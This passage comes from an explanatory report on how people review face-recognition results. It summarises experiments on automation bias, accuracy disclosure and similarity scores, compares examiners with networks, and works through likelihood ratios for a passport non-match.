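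The researchers also calculated how far each person moved towards the machine. They coded the four answers as −2, −1, 1 and 2 and put the machine's score on the same scale. When the person and the machine were at least one point apart, the influence was

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{machine's suggestion} - \text{first answer}}$$

If someone first answers "probably yes" (1), sees the machine's firm "no" (−2) and changes to "probably not" (−1), they have moved two of the three points towards the machine's answer, an influence of 0.67. With the 5% machine and hard pairs, people moved towards the machine in 22% of cases, away from it in 4%, and not at all in the rest. People usually kept their first answer, but they changed often enough to lose nearly a third of their correct answers.

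People also rejected many correct suggestions. With the 95% machine, their final accuracy on hard pairs was 65%, or 10 or 11 mistakes out of 30. At most two of those could have come from accepting a wrong suggestion, so at least eight were made when the machine's suggestion was right. In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had seen the normal pairs rated the more accurate machines as more useful. Those who had seen the hard pairs rated accurate and inaccurate machines much more alike, presumably because people who can't judge the faces have little basis for judging the machine.

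Each row of results for one set of pairs comes from only 20 people, whose accuracy varied widely, so the drop from 54% to 38% is more informative than the small changes elsewhere in the table. A network can be wrong about most of the same-person pairs in a particular group, as the best network in the infant study was about the youngest children, even though no agency would knowingly use a machine that is wrong 95% of the time. A reviewer who checks such rejections without being warned about babies' photographs would be in much the same position as the people given the machine that was right only 5% of the time.

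### Telling people how accurate the system is

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested whether people give a face-matching system's answers the right weight when they know its error rate. In the first of three preregistered experiments, they used the real answers of FaceNet, a freely available network that was about 93% accurate on their photographs. FaceNet made 14 errors. In eight of these, it reported two photographs of the same person as different people. Seven of those eight pairs showed Arab men, although only half of all the photographs did.

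In the first experiment, 94 participants recruited at German universities judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. In one block they had no help. In the other three they saw the network's answers and were told that it was 95% accurate, told that it was 70% accurate, or given no accuracy figure. The network's real accuracy was the same in all three. Participants did better with the network's answers than without help when they were told it was 95% accurate or given no figure. The improvement with the 70% figure was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Performance did not differ clearly between the three blocks with help.

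Kokje and colleagues' statistical model may explain why the stated accuracy made so little difference overall. A typical participant who believed the system was 95% accurate would judge about 95% of typical pairs correctly when the system was right and about 73% when it was wrong. For a participant who believed it was 70% accurate, the figures are about 94% and 79%. Over all 192 pairs, of which the system got 178 right and 14 wrong, the more sceptical participant would avoid about one mistake by resisting wrong answers but make nearly two new ones by rejecting right answers. These differences are uncertain because none of the direct comparisons between the stated accuracies was statistically significant.

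Carragher and Hancock varied how accurate the system really was. People did better with the good system's help and ignored much of the bad one's advice, whether or not they knew how accurate it was. Telling them that the bad system, which was 54.8% accurate, was nearly useless made no clear difference, so they must have noticed some of its mistakes themselves. Mistakes are much harder to notice when a system makes only one in several hundred pairs.

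A single figure also averages over very different faces and photographs, but the reviewer needs the figure for pairs like the one on the screen.

### When almost everyone is genuine

Most experiments use equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, but nearly every applicant at a passport counter is genuine. In their second experiment, Kokje and colleagues asked 78 people to judge three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed two different people. The participants did not know these percentages. In each block, the network's answer was wrong for three pairs.

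Neither overall accuracy nor the harm done by the network's wrong answers changed significantly, but people became more willing to answer "same" when different-person pairs were rare. This helps genuine applicants whom the network has rejected, but also impostors. The block with 5% different-person pairs had only two of them, and the network was wrong about one, so the experiment can't show how often people would catch a rare impostor. The blocks also used different photographs, which may have varied in difficulty.

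Howard and colleagues predict a related habit at borders, where staff may get used to explaining away and overruling non-matches because most have an innocent explanation. This is the opposite of automation bias, and an officer with a long record of harmless overrides could develop the habit without noticing. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the prediction.

### Showing the similarity score

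In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, seeing a network's similarity score did not help people catch its mistakes. The 75 participants judged 80 pairs with only the network's answer and 80 with the score as well. The score raised accuracy by just 1.1 percentage points, and all of the gain came from pairs the network got right. People were about 29 percentage points less accurate on pairs it got wrong. Most of those pairs had scores near the threshold, a sign that the answer was doubtful, but people did not use this information.

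The way the percentage was calculated may have hidden the warning. The network counted any pair below 60% as different people, so a pair with 59% similarity appeared as a mismatch, even though 59% sounds more like "same" than "different". Reviewers can't interpret such a number without knowing the threshold. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Carragher and Hancock told their participants that the threshold was 0.50 and gave the system's two errors scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and the scores still brought no statistically clear improvement. Ng's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, likewise found that showing scores beside wrong labels did not affect people's decisions.

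Kokje and colleagues also found that people were more certain of their answers when they saw the percentage. This is a drawback if the answer is wrong, because a reviewer who feels certain is less likely to ask for a second opinion. Showing the score without a "same" or "different" label may work better. Kokje and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Mueller and colleagues in which this made people's answers less biased, but no more accurate overall.

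### Answering first, feedback and warnings

The officer could also have compared the photographs and recorded an answer before looking at the result. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence from other kinds of task that answering first makes people less likely to accept a machine's errors. For faces, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compares showing the advice alongside the photographs to showing it at another point. From this and two similar studies, Kokje and colleagues conclude that answering first changes how people rely on the system and how confident they are, but has no significant effect on overall accuracy.

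Answering first doesn't make people immune to wrong suggestions either. Everyone who changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the 5% machine's suggestion had answered first. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues did not include a group that saw the suggestion from the start, so the study can't show whether such a group would have done worse. Answering first also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the result, which is useful whether or not it improves accuracy. A supervisor can then tell whether an officer already agreed with the network or gave in to it, and an agency can combine the two judgements by a fixed rule instead of leaving the officer to weigh them.

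Feedback can make people's judgements worse. In one of Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, as Kokje and colleagues describe it, people first completed a round in which every label was right and they learned how well they had done. Afterwards they relied on the labels more and made more mistakes when the labels were wrong. Officers who use a good system every day would learn to rely on it in much the same way, since they might process hundreds of applicants before meeting one of its errors. Feedback that deliberately includes past errors might work better, but none of these studies tried it.

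Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found something similar with a machine that was 95% accurate for the first ten pairs, 50% for the next ten and 5% for the last ten. On the normal pairs, people who did not know about the changes fell from 71% correct to 67%. Others, who were told whenever the machine changed but not whether the new one was better or worse, fell from 70% to 69%. The researchers conclude that a simple notice can prevent over-reliance. This is plausible, and a notice after each software update would cost an agency almost nothing, but the two declines differ by only three points, which could easily be chance with 20 people in each group.

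Kokje and colleagues suggest changing the system instead, so that it refers a pair to a person only when the pair's score is close to the threshold. The reviewer would see fewer cases and know that each was doubtful. Like an "inconclusive" band, this would miss a genuine pair that scores far below the threshold.

### Professionals and what the experiments leave out

Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers, who risked nothing by being wrong. Ng tested 28 people from a professional association for face matching, 17 of them facial examiners, and 28 novices of the same ages and genders. Each person judged 40 pairs, gave a confidence rating, saw a label, rated their trust in it and answered again. The labels were wrong for half the pairs.

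When the labels were right, the professionals were correct on 95.4% of pairs and the novices on 87.5%. When the labels were wrong, the professionals were correct on 71.8% and the novices on 68.2%, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The professionals trusted the labels less than the novices did, and both groups rated wrong labels lower than right ones, but this distrust did not fully protect them from error. People in both groups were more likely to change an answer when they had been less confident in it.

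Ng also counted changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Among professionals, the rate was 14.8% on same-person pairs and 8.8% on different-person pairs. Among novices, it was 15.5% and 9.4%. Unlike in the earlier studies, people gave up correct "same" answers more readily than correct "different" ones. This may be partly because the photographs varied in pose, expression and distance from the camera, so a person who saw the label "different" could easily find a difference to support it. There are even more differences to find when one of the photographs is from an old passport.

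This is the best evidence here that a wrong "different" result can still mislead trained people, but it comes from a small and mixed group. The professionals also included police investigators, facial reviewers and six people in other roles. Half of the system's labels were wrong, which made it worse than any system an agency would use. The professionals also had to choose between "match" and "non-match", while an examiner doing casework has far more time and can answer "inconclusive". Casework may therefore protect against wrong results better than the experiment suggests. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports an effect that applies to any officer with a queue, so a busy counter probably gives less protection.

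The experiments also gave people little to go on except the faces. Kokje and colleagues used grey, closely cropped pictures, so participants had almost no information that the network lacked. Even if people do worse than the network alone under these conditions, an officer who has found a fingerprint record or a third photograph should not necessarily defer to the network. All these studies also used unfamiliar faces. Someone who has known the applicant for twenty years would probably be harder to sway with a wrong label, but the experiments can't show how much harder.

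## When a person and a network disagree, who is more often right?

If the officer writes down an answer before seeing the network's, the agency has two separate judgements of the same photographs. Examiners and networks have had similar accuracy for some years, so it is hard to settle a conflict by siding with whichever has the better record, though that seems natural.

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 pairs of photographs to 57 examiners, several other groups of people and four networks built between 2015 and 2017. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in which one photograph in each pair showed a person wearing a mask. The table gives AUC scores, where 0.5 is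 chance and 1 is perfect. The figures for people are group medians.

| Judge | 2018 test | Masked faces, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | – |
| Examiners working alone | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Professional teams | – | 0.95 |
| Weakest network | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Best network | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The best network of 2017 scored only slightly higher than the median examiner. The test had 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, which gives 96 ways to compare one of each. The network rated the same-person pair as the better match in 92 of these comparisons, and the median examiner did so in about 89. Just over a third of the examiners did better than the network, while at least one did worse than the median student.

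In the masked test, three of the six networks, all from after 2019, made no ordering errors. But Noyes and colleagues had picked the 20 pairs that people found hardest in a pilot study, which put people at a disadvantage. The 2018 test used pairs that both people and older algorithms had found difficult. Most pairs at a passport counter are easier, so these scores don't show whether people or networks would make fewer mistakes there.

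### Averaging the two judgements

An agency can combine the examiner's and the network's answers by a fixed rule, which researchers call fusion. In the 2018 study, averaging one examiner's ratings with the best network's scores gave a median AUC of 1.0, better than averaging two examiners' ratings. An examiner combined with the 2016 network did about as well as two examiners, and adding the 2015 network brought no improvement.

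Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, examined when such a partnership helps. They reused the answers of all 73 people in the 2015 test of forensic examiners, numbered from 1 (surest of "same") to 5 (surest of "different"). For the same pairs, a network supplied the distance between the two embeddings, which is larger when the embeddings are less alike. The researchers put these distances on the people's scale with the formula

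$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\,(h_{\max} - h_{\min}) + h_{\min}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the distance for pair *i*, *s*min and *s*max are the smallest and largest distances in the test, and *h*min and *h*max are the lowest and highest human ratings. The researchers then averaged the rescaled distance with the person's rating.

Suppose the distances run from 20 to 120 and the passport pair has a distance of 95. That is three-quarters of the way up the range, so the rescaled score is 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4, which leans towards "different". If the officer's rating is 2, the average is 3, the middle of the scale. The agency still needs a cut-off to turn that average into a decision, and AUC doesn't provide one because it measures only how well a judge ranks the pairs.

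Averaging a network's scores with a person's ratings improves the ranking mainly where the network's scores are close together. Suppose a lower score means that two photographs are more likely to show the same person, and a network gives a same-person pair 3.2 and a different-person pair 3.0. If a person rates them 2 and 4, the averages are 2.6 and 3.5, which puts the pairs in the right order. If the network had given them 4.8 and 1.2, the same ratings would have produced averages of 3.4 and 2.6, and the order would still be wrong. Averaging therefore does little to correct the error when a network gives a very low similarity score to two photographs of one person, as it may when one shows a baby and the other a schoolchild.

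The benefit of averaging also depends on how close the person and the network are in accuracy, which the 2025 paper calls the proximal accuracy rule. Phillips and colleagues measured the benefit by subtracting the higher of the two individual AUCs from the AUC of the averaged judgments. It fell steadily as the accuracy gap between person and network grew, with a correlation of −0.90. The network alone had an AUC of 0.947, and averaging in the judgments of a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve on that. Most people who trailed the network by more than 0.092 made the result worse than the network alone.

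When the researchers combined the network with each person, the mean AUC was 0.962, but 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the network alone, and the lowest scored 0.874. They then combined it only with people inside the 0.092 limit and used the network's score alone for the rest. The mean rose slightly, to 0.969, but the main gain was protection from the weakest reviewers, since by design no result fell below 0.947.

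An agency can't just copy the limit of 0.092. Phillips and colleagues found it by trying different values on the same answers, and when they did this with the 2018 test, the best limit was 0.188, about twice as large. On that test, combining the network with everyone gave a mean of 0.944, while the network alone scored 0.958. An agency would have to test its own officers and software on the kind of photographs they handle.

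The network in the main analysis and the test were both ten years old when the paper appeared. The same network had scored only 0.68 in the 2018 study, no better than the students, so the gap between a person and a network can change greatly with the photographs. People can help newer networks less. Three of them made no ordering errors in the masked test, so averaging could not have improved their rankings. The person should answer before seeing the network's answer, because participants in the study by Carragher and Hancock often did not correct a system's errors once they had seen its answer.

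### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

A person and a network can correct each other only if they make mistakes on different pairs. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, compared people with six commercial systems on four matching tests, with 700 pairs in all. They checked whether the pairs that people often misjudged were also the ones on which a system's scores pointed less clearly to the right answer. The rank correlation averaged 0.41 for same-person pairs and 0.27 for different-person pairs, where 1 would mean that people and the system found the pairs difficult in exactly the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

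The systems correlated more with one another (0.72 on average) than with people (0.57). A person who is accurate enough and has not seen the first network's result is therefore more likely than a second network to catch a mistake in it.

Towler and colleagues made a similar comparison between 177 people and 10 networks, using the 20 pairs from the European laboratory test. On same-person pairs, the average correlation was 0.27 overall and 0.40 for examiners alone. On different-person pairs it was −0.19, so the networks tended to give higher scores to strangers who looked less alike to people. However, this result rests on only seven pairs, and one or two unusual ones could reverse it. The weak agreement that Hancock and colleagues found is a safer guide because it comes from about 260 different-person pairs.

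The two studies had similar results for same-person pairs. When a network rejects two photographs of the same woman, people are somewhat more likely than usual to make the same mistake, but many will still get the pair right. The fusion results from the European test are consistent with this, since combining a person with a network almost always worked better than combining two people or two networks.

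Some of the difference comes from information the network never receives. *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails* (Rice, Phillips and colleagues, 2013) tested people on photographs, selected with the help of algorithms, in which the faces held almost no useful information about identity. People who saw only the face were close to guessing. People were accurate when they saw the whole person, and just as accurate when the face was removed. They said they had relied heavily on facial features, but their eye movements contradicted this. An officer may likewise judge an applicant's identity correctly but be mistaken about what led to that judgment. In the passport case, though, the officer can make little use of the body because the old photograph shows only a head.

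People also react to changes that networks largely ignore. Hancock and colleagues used software to make photographed faces look like the opposite sex or another race, then compared each altered face with an ordinary photograph of the same person. The system that did best on the normal tests still matched every man altered to look female and 76% of the men altered to look Black. The researchers expect people to reject such pairs at once, though they didn't test this. The experiment helps explain how an excellent system can report a match that looks absurd to a passport officer, although travellers' faces aren't digitally altered.

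### What accuracy figures can show about a disagreement

Suppose a network is right about 95% of a set of pairs and a person is right about 80%. If both must answer "same" or "different", exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Let *a* be the share of all pairs that only the person gets right and *b* the share that only the network gets right. The pairs that both get right count equally towards each judge's accuracy, so they cancel:

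$$b - a = 0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15$$

If the person also misses every pair that the network misses, the network is right in every disagreement. If they never miss the same pair, the network alone is wrong on 5% of pairs and the person alone on 20%, so the person is right in one disagreement in five. The more accurate of the two is right in most disagreements over the whole set, but average accuracy alone doesn't show whether the other is right in 20% of them or none.

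It also can't show who is more often right in a particular kind of disagreement, such as the passport case, where the network has reported "different" and the officer thinks "same". One of the tests that Hancock and colleagues used shows how much this matters. It had 96 pairs, half of them showing the same person, built around very varied pictures of two similar-looking Dutch television presenters. Sixty people took the test, and the researchers ran each system at the threshold its maker recommended. These are the results for people and for two of the six systems.

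| Judge | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 70.5% | 74.9% |
| System 1 | 97.9% | 100% |
| System 5 | 35.4% | 97.9% |

Out of 100 same-person pairs, System 5 rejects about 65 and a typical person rejects about 30. Even if all 30 are among the 65, the person correctly accepts the other 35. Out of 100 pairs of strangers, the person wrongly accepts about 25, and so is wrong in at most 25 disagreements about strangers. The person is therefore right in at least 35 out of 60 disagreements with System 5, or 58%. System 1 rejects only about two of the same-person pairs, so the person would be right in at most 2 out of 27 disagreements with it.

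System 5 had a higher AUC than people's pooled answers over all four tests (0.982 compared with 0.967), but its threshold was much too strict for these photographs. It was therefore usually wrong when it rejected a pair that a person accepted. An officer who knows only that the network has the higher AUC could side with it in those disagreements. The systems date from 2019, and half the pairs showed two different people, so the percentages don't apply to a modern passport counter. With fewer impostors, the person would be right more often in these disagreements with either system.

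When a person answers "same" and the network disagrees, the most relevant error rate is how often that person wrongly says "same" about two different people. Examiners seem to make this mistake rarely. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, examiners picked the wrong person less often than other groups but missed the right one just as often. In the 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, examiners gave the strongest "same person" rating to 0.9% of different-person pairs, or about 4 out of 456 judgements. They gave the strongest "different" rating to 1.8% of same-person pairs.

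Less confident answers should carry less weight. In the masked test, where Noyes and colleagues counted even weak support as an answer, examiners wrongly leaned towards "same" on 15.1% of different-person pairs and towards "different" on 17.7% of same-person pairs. Teams wrongly leaned towards "different" on 7.7% of same-person pairs. An examiner and a network that agree on a non-match can therefore both be wrong.

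### Results from hard and disputed pairs

*Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023) comes closest to measuring who is right more often. Sixty people judged thousands of face pairs, many of which were difficult for at least one of three networks. Each network result had a certainty score from 0 to 100%, which is presumably lowest when the similarity score is near the threshold. The participants didn't see the networks' answers.

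People were more accurate than the networks' average only where the networks' certainty was below 10%. This supports sending pairs near the threshold to a person, but it also suggests that an untrained person does better only in a narrow range. In a first round with 40 pairs, participants averaged 67% correct and did worse on same-person pairs than on different-person pairs, so people are weaker in the officer's kind of conflict.

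Knoche and Rigoll then replaced a network's answer with a person's when the network's certainty was low and the person's was sufficiently higher. A replacement changes the result only if the two disagree, so the net gain in correct answers is the number of replacements where only the person was right minus the number where only the network was right. Their collection of 6,000 pairs with age gaps is the closest to the passport case.

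| Network | Correct without people | Human answers used | Disagreements won minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 93.85% | 241 | 11 |
| FaceTrans | 94.93% | 187 | 0 |
| ProdPoly | 96.03% | 17 | 6 |

With FaceTrans, people corrected exactly as many answers as they spoiled. The largest gain in the study was on masked faces, where ArcFace scored only 73.5% alone and using 1,871 human answers added 141 correct results. We can't tell from these totals how often people were right when they disagreed with the network, because many of the human answers used must have agreed with it. The researchers chose the certainty limits by trial, apparently on the same pairs, so the gains might be smaller on a new set. Some participants may have recognised the people in the photographs, which would have helped them.

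Edakoth and colleagues studied the opposite conflict with newer software. Their 801 untrained reviewers didn't see the systems' answers, but one of four commercial systems had scored every pair they judged as a match, so a reviewer who answered "different" was disagreeing with the system. The researchers grouped the false matches by how strict a setting they could pass. At the laxest settings, with false match rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest, with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%.

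A strict threshold thus lets through fewer strangers, but those it does let through are also harder for people to tell apart. This is further evidence that people and networks make some of the same errors. The overlap is far from complete, since untrained people still did not accept nearly four in five of the false matches in the strictest group. Edakoth and colleagues chose the highest-scoring strangers in each group, so reviewers would probably do better with typical ones.

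The four systems were about equally accurate, but some systems' false matches were harder for reviewers to catch. In the strictest group, reviewers wrongly accepted roughly 17% to 29% of the false matches, depending on the system. The researchers suggest that agencies consider this when choosing software. This is sensible, but each system contributed only three false matches to the strictest group, so one pair of unusually similar faces could explain much of the difference.

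Reviewers were worse at recognising genuine matches. They answered "same" for only 67% of the same-person pairs, all of which the systems had accepted even at the strictest setting, so reviewers who disagreed with the system about these pairs were wrong. If genuine matches and false matches from the strictest group were equally common, reviewers would be right in about 71% of their disagreements with the system (79 out of 112). At a counter where almost every match is genuine, most of their objections would be wrong.

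The mix of pairs may have contributed to the low figure. Each reviewer saw nine different-person pairs and only three same-person pairs, and Edakoth and colleagues accept that this could have encouraged them to answer "different". Results from Hancock and colleagues offer some support. On the Kent test, which had 200 same-person pairs and 20 different-person pairs, people accepted 78% of the same-person pairs and wrongly accepted 36% of the different-person pairs. Both figures were higher than on the three tests with equal numbers of each, as one would expect if people adjust to the mix.

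But on those balanced tests people accepted only 68% to 74% of same-person pairs, so the nine-to-three mix probably explains only a small part of the 67%. The choice of photographs may explain more, because the same-person pairs were the lowest-scoring ones that passed the strictest setting. The researchers also counted "I am not sure" as "different". None of the same-person pairs was a false non-match, so the study can't show how often untrained reviewers would correctly accept an applicant the network had wrongly rejected.

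### The data that would settle it

To find out who is more often right when they disagree, researchers would need to record both answers to every pair and sort the pairs into four groups: both right, only the person right, only the network right, and both wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does this for tasks other than face matching. It finds relatively few items on which a human could correct the AI, and argues that the difficulty is identifying those items and sending them to a person. In one of its tasks, human and AI errors hardly overlapped.

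For faces, the table would have to list same-person and different-person pairs separately and have separate versions for children, long age gaps and poor pictures. It should also include the similarity score, since a person who disagrees with the network may be right far more often when the score is just below the threshold than when it is near zero.

A passport agency could collect most of this during its ordinary work. Officers would record an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the network's result. The agency would later establish the truth in a random sample of disputed cases, using fingerprints or other evidence that doesn't depend on the face. About 400 resolved disputes would be enough to estimate the officers' success rate to within five percentage points. With thousands of false rejections per million genuine applicants, a large agency would collect disputes over genuine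 applicants quickly. Disputes over impostors would take much longer to collect, and without them the agency could not tell how often its officers wrongly declared a match.

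## How much should a "different people" result count as evidence?

An agency without such records can still estimate roughly what a non-match is worth from the system's two error rates. Forensic scientists express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio (LR). This is the probability of a finding if the photographs show one person, divided by its probability if they show two:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{same person})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{different people})}$$

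A ratio of 10 favours "same person", a ratio of 1/10 favours "different people" equally strongly, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The ratio does not give the probability that the photographs show one person. That also depends on the prior odds, which are the odds of "same person" before anyone considers the finding. If 99 applicants in 100 are genuine, the prior odds are 99 to 1. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds:

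$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR$$

### What a match and a non-match are worth

If the photographs show one person, the probability of a non-match is the false non-match rate (FNMR). If they show two people, it is 1 minus the false match rate (FMR). The likelihood ratios are therefore

$$LR_{\text{non-match}} = \frac{\text{FNMR}}{1 - \text{FMR}} \approx \text{FNMR} \qquad\qquad LR_{\text{match}} = \frac{1 - \text{FNMR}}{\text{FMR}}$$

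NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logging in to online services, require a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. For a system exactly at those limits, a non-match divides the odds of "same person" by about 20 (0.9999/0.05), while a match multiplies them by 9,500 (0.95/0.0001).

A non-match is weaker evidence than a match because, at a strict threshold, two photos of the same person fail to match much more often than photos of two strangers match. Lowering the false match rate (FMR) further would hardly strengthen a non-match. Its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a non-match if the photos show the same person divided by the probability if they show different people, can't fall below the false non-match rate (FNMR).

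The table applies the formulas to error rates from NIST's tests, the infant study by Hossain and colleagues, and *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, in which Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute tested a commercial system on computer-generated people.

| Photographs | FMR | FNMR | A non-match divides the odds by | A match multiplies the odds by |
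|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and border photo, best system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 714 | 998,600 |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart, median system | 1 in 100,000 | 0.61% | 164 | 99,390 |
| NIST's limits for logging in | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 20 | 9,500 |
| Border and kiosk photo, median system | 1 in 100,000 | 13.17% | 7.6 | 86,830 |
| Passport photo and simulated surveillance video | 1 in 1,000 | 44.0% | 2.3 | 560 |
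| Babies under 6 months, and again about two years later | 1 in 1,000 | 85.1% | 1.2 | 149 |

A non-match between two good portraits of an adult is strong evidence that they show different people. For photographs of babies, it is almost no evidence, because the network also rejects most pairs that show the same baby. An officer who applies the supplier's headline false non-match rate (FNMR) to a blurred or very old photograph will therefore give the non-match far too much weight.

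These ratios also assume that an impostor is a random stranger, not a chosen lookalike. In Geradts's study, the systems matched 47% to 66% of passport pictures of artificial "twins" made from the same written description. If a lookalike impostor had a 50% chance of matching, a non-match would be stronger evidence than a match. The non-match would still divide the odds that the pictures show the same person by 10, while a match would multiply them by only 1.9 (0.95/0.5).

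### Working through a disagreement

Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner says "same" for 90% of same-person pairs and 5% of different-person pairs. The examiner's "same" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. If the examiner and the network make their mistakes independently, the combined likelihood ratio is the examiner's ratio multiplied by the network's.

| Prior odds of "same person" | Network's FNMR | New odds | Probability of "same person" |
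|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5% | 1 × 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 | 47% |
| 1 to 1 | 44% | 1 × 18 × 0.44 = 7.9 | 89% |
| 99 to 1 | 5% | 99 × 18 × 0.05 = 89 | 99% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.61% | 99 × 18 × 0.0061 = 10.9 | 92% |

The third row is easier to follow as a count. Among 10,000 applicants, 9,900 are genuine and 100 are impostors. The network rejects 495 of the genuine applicants and nearly all the impostors, so about 83% of the people it rejects are genuine. The examiner then says "same" for about 446 of those genuine applicants and 5 of the impostors, so an applicant whom the network rejects but the examiner calls "same" has a 99% chance of being genuine.

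The last row uses the long-gap mugshot figure, the closest available to the passport case. But the officer is not an examiner, and an untrained judgement is weaker evidence. In the Sydney tests, "same" had a ratio of about 6.7, which would lower the 92% to 80%. If only one applicant in 1,000 were an impostor, that figure would rise to 98%. The share of impostors matters as much as anyone's skill with faces, and an office may know it only roughly. If the resemblance between the pictures has already raised the prior odds, counting it again as the officer's "same" would use the same evidence twice.

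The value of 18 may be too high for difficult photographs. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) estimated likelihood ratios from the answers of the 57 examiners whom Phillips and colleagues tested in 2018. They fitted a bell curve to the examiners' answers for each pair of photographs. They then added up the curves separately for same-person and different-person pairs, and compared the heights of the two totals at each pair's average answer.

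The ratios for the 12 same-person pairs ranged from 0.89 to 27, with a median of 4.4, and only three exceeded 18. Using the median instead of 18 lowers the 47% in the first row to 18%, but lowers the 99% in the third row only to 96%.

Aggadi and colleagues also compared their likelihood ratios with the verbal scale used in two European laboratory tests. The scale assigns a range of ratios to each phrase. For a typical pair that favoured "same person", about three-quarters of the examiners chose a phrase that implied a higher ratio than the researchers had calculated. An office should therefore not treat "strong support" as a measured number. The calculated ratios describe the examiners as a group and depend on the difficulty of the pairs. In another provider's test, the ratios reached 506.

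The same arithmetic applies when the network returns a match and the examiner says "different". With the illustrative figures, the examiner's "different" has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, which divides the odds of "same person" by 9.5. At NIST's limits the match multiplies those odds by 9,500, for a combined factor of 1,000. Starting from even odds, the probability of "same person" is then 99.9%, and the examiner would need much better evidence to overturn the match.

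In a police search where the wanted person is equally likely to be any of a million people on file, the prior odds for each are about one to a million. A match raises the probability for one of them to only about 1%, because around a hundred strangers would match too. If the examiner then says "different", the probability falls to 0.1%. An investigator who still defers to the match is almost certainly pursuing the wrong person.

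### When one poor photograph misleads both judges

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the examiner does as well on genuine pairs the network has rejected as on other genuine pairs. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the equivalent assumption in medicine a strong one. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests share a weakness, the second detects fewer of the cases that the first has missed.

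The examiner might accept only 60% of the genuine pairs that the network rejects, instead of 90%. The rate for strangers would stay near 5%, because the network rejects almost all pairs of strangers. The examiner's "same" would then have a likelihood ratio of 12, and the 47% in the first row would fall to 38%.

Blur can change how often the examiner says "same", both for genuine pairs and for strangers. *Prioritising quality*, a study of forensic facial comparison, found that pictures with the worst quality score were particularly likely to lead analysts to an incorrect match. Suppose a picture is so blurred that the network rejects 44% of genuine pairs, while the examiner says "same" for 60% of genuine pairs and 30% of strangers. The examiner's "same" is then only twice as likely for a genuine pair as for strangers, so the odds that the pair is genuine are 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 and the probability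 is 47%, not the 89% in the second row.

In the extreme case, the blur hides every difference from the examiner and every similarity from the network. The examiner then says "same" and the network reports "different" no matter who is in the picture. Their answers have a combined likelihood ratio of 1, so the officer's prior odds don't change.

A visible problem that affects only the network doesn't make the examiner's answer less reliable. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* notes that masks, injuries and make-up can cause false non-matches and that a person may detect them more easily. If the examiner can see why the network failed and can still compare the rest of the face, the 89% is a fair estimate.

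Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of agreement. If the examiner and the network both say "different", multiplying their ratios as if they were independent divides the odds of "same person" by 190. But if the examiner rejects 40% of the genuine pairs that the network rejects, the odds should be divided by only about 48. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on reporting laboratory tests of honey, suggests a cautious rule of counting only one of the findings when they may be strongly correlated. That rule works when the findings agree, but when they disagree, the choice of which one to count would decide the outcome.

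### How costs set the decision

The officer still has to decide what to do with a probability of 99%. Renewing the passport has the lower expected cost if

$$\text{odds of "same person"} > \frac{\text{cost of accepting an impostor}}{\text{cost of refusing a genuine applicant}}$$

In the third row, the odds were 89 to 1 that the applicant was genuine. The officer should renew if accepting an impostor is 50 times as bad as refusing a genuine applicant, but should refuse if it is 200 times as bad, even though the applicant is almost certainly genuine.

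A further check is often better than renewing or refusing at once. Suppose refusing a genuine applicant carries a loss of 1 unit, accepting an impostor a loss of 50, and a fingerprint check that settles the matter a loss of 0.1. If the probability of an impostor is about 0.011, renewing at once has an expected loss of about 0.011 × 50, or 0.55 units. Refusing has an expected loss of about 0.99, and checking 0.1. Checking remains the best choice until the probability of an impostor falls below one in 500.

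The threshold already reflects a judgement about how much harm errors do, because system owners count on a second attempt or another method to correct most false non-matches. NIST requires login services to offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics. Where no alternative exists, a false non-match does more harm, and the same strict threshold is harder to justify.

### Why the score is more informative than "match" or "non-match"

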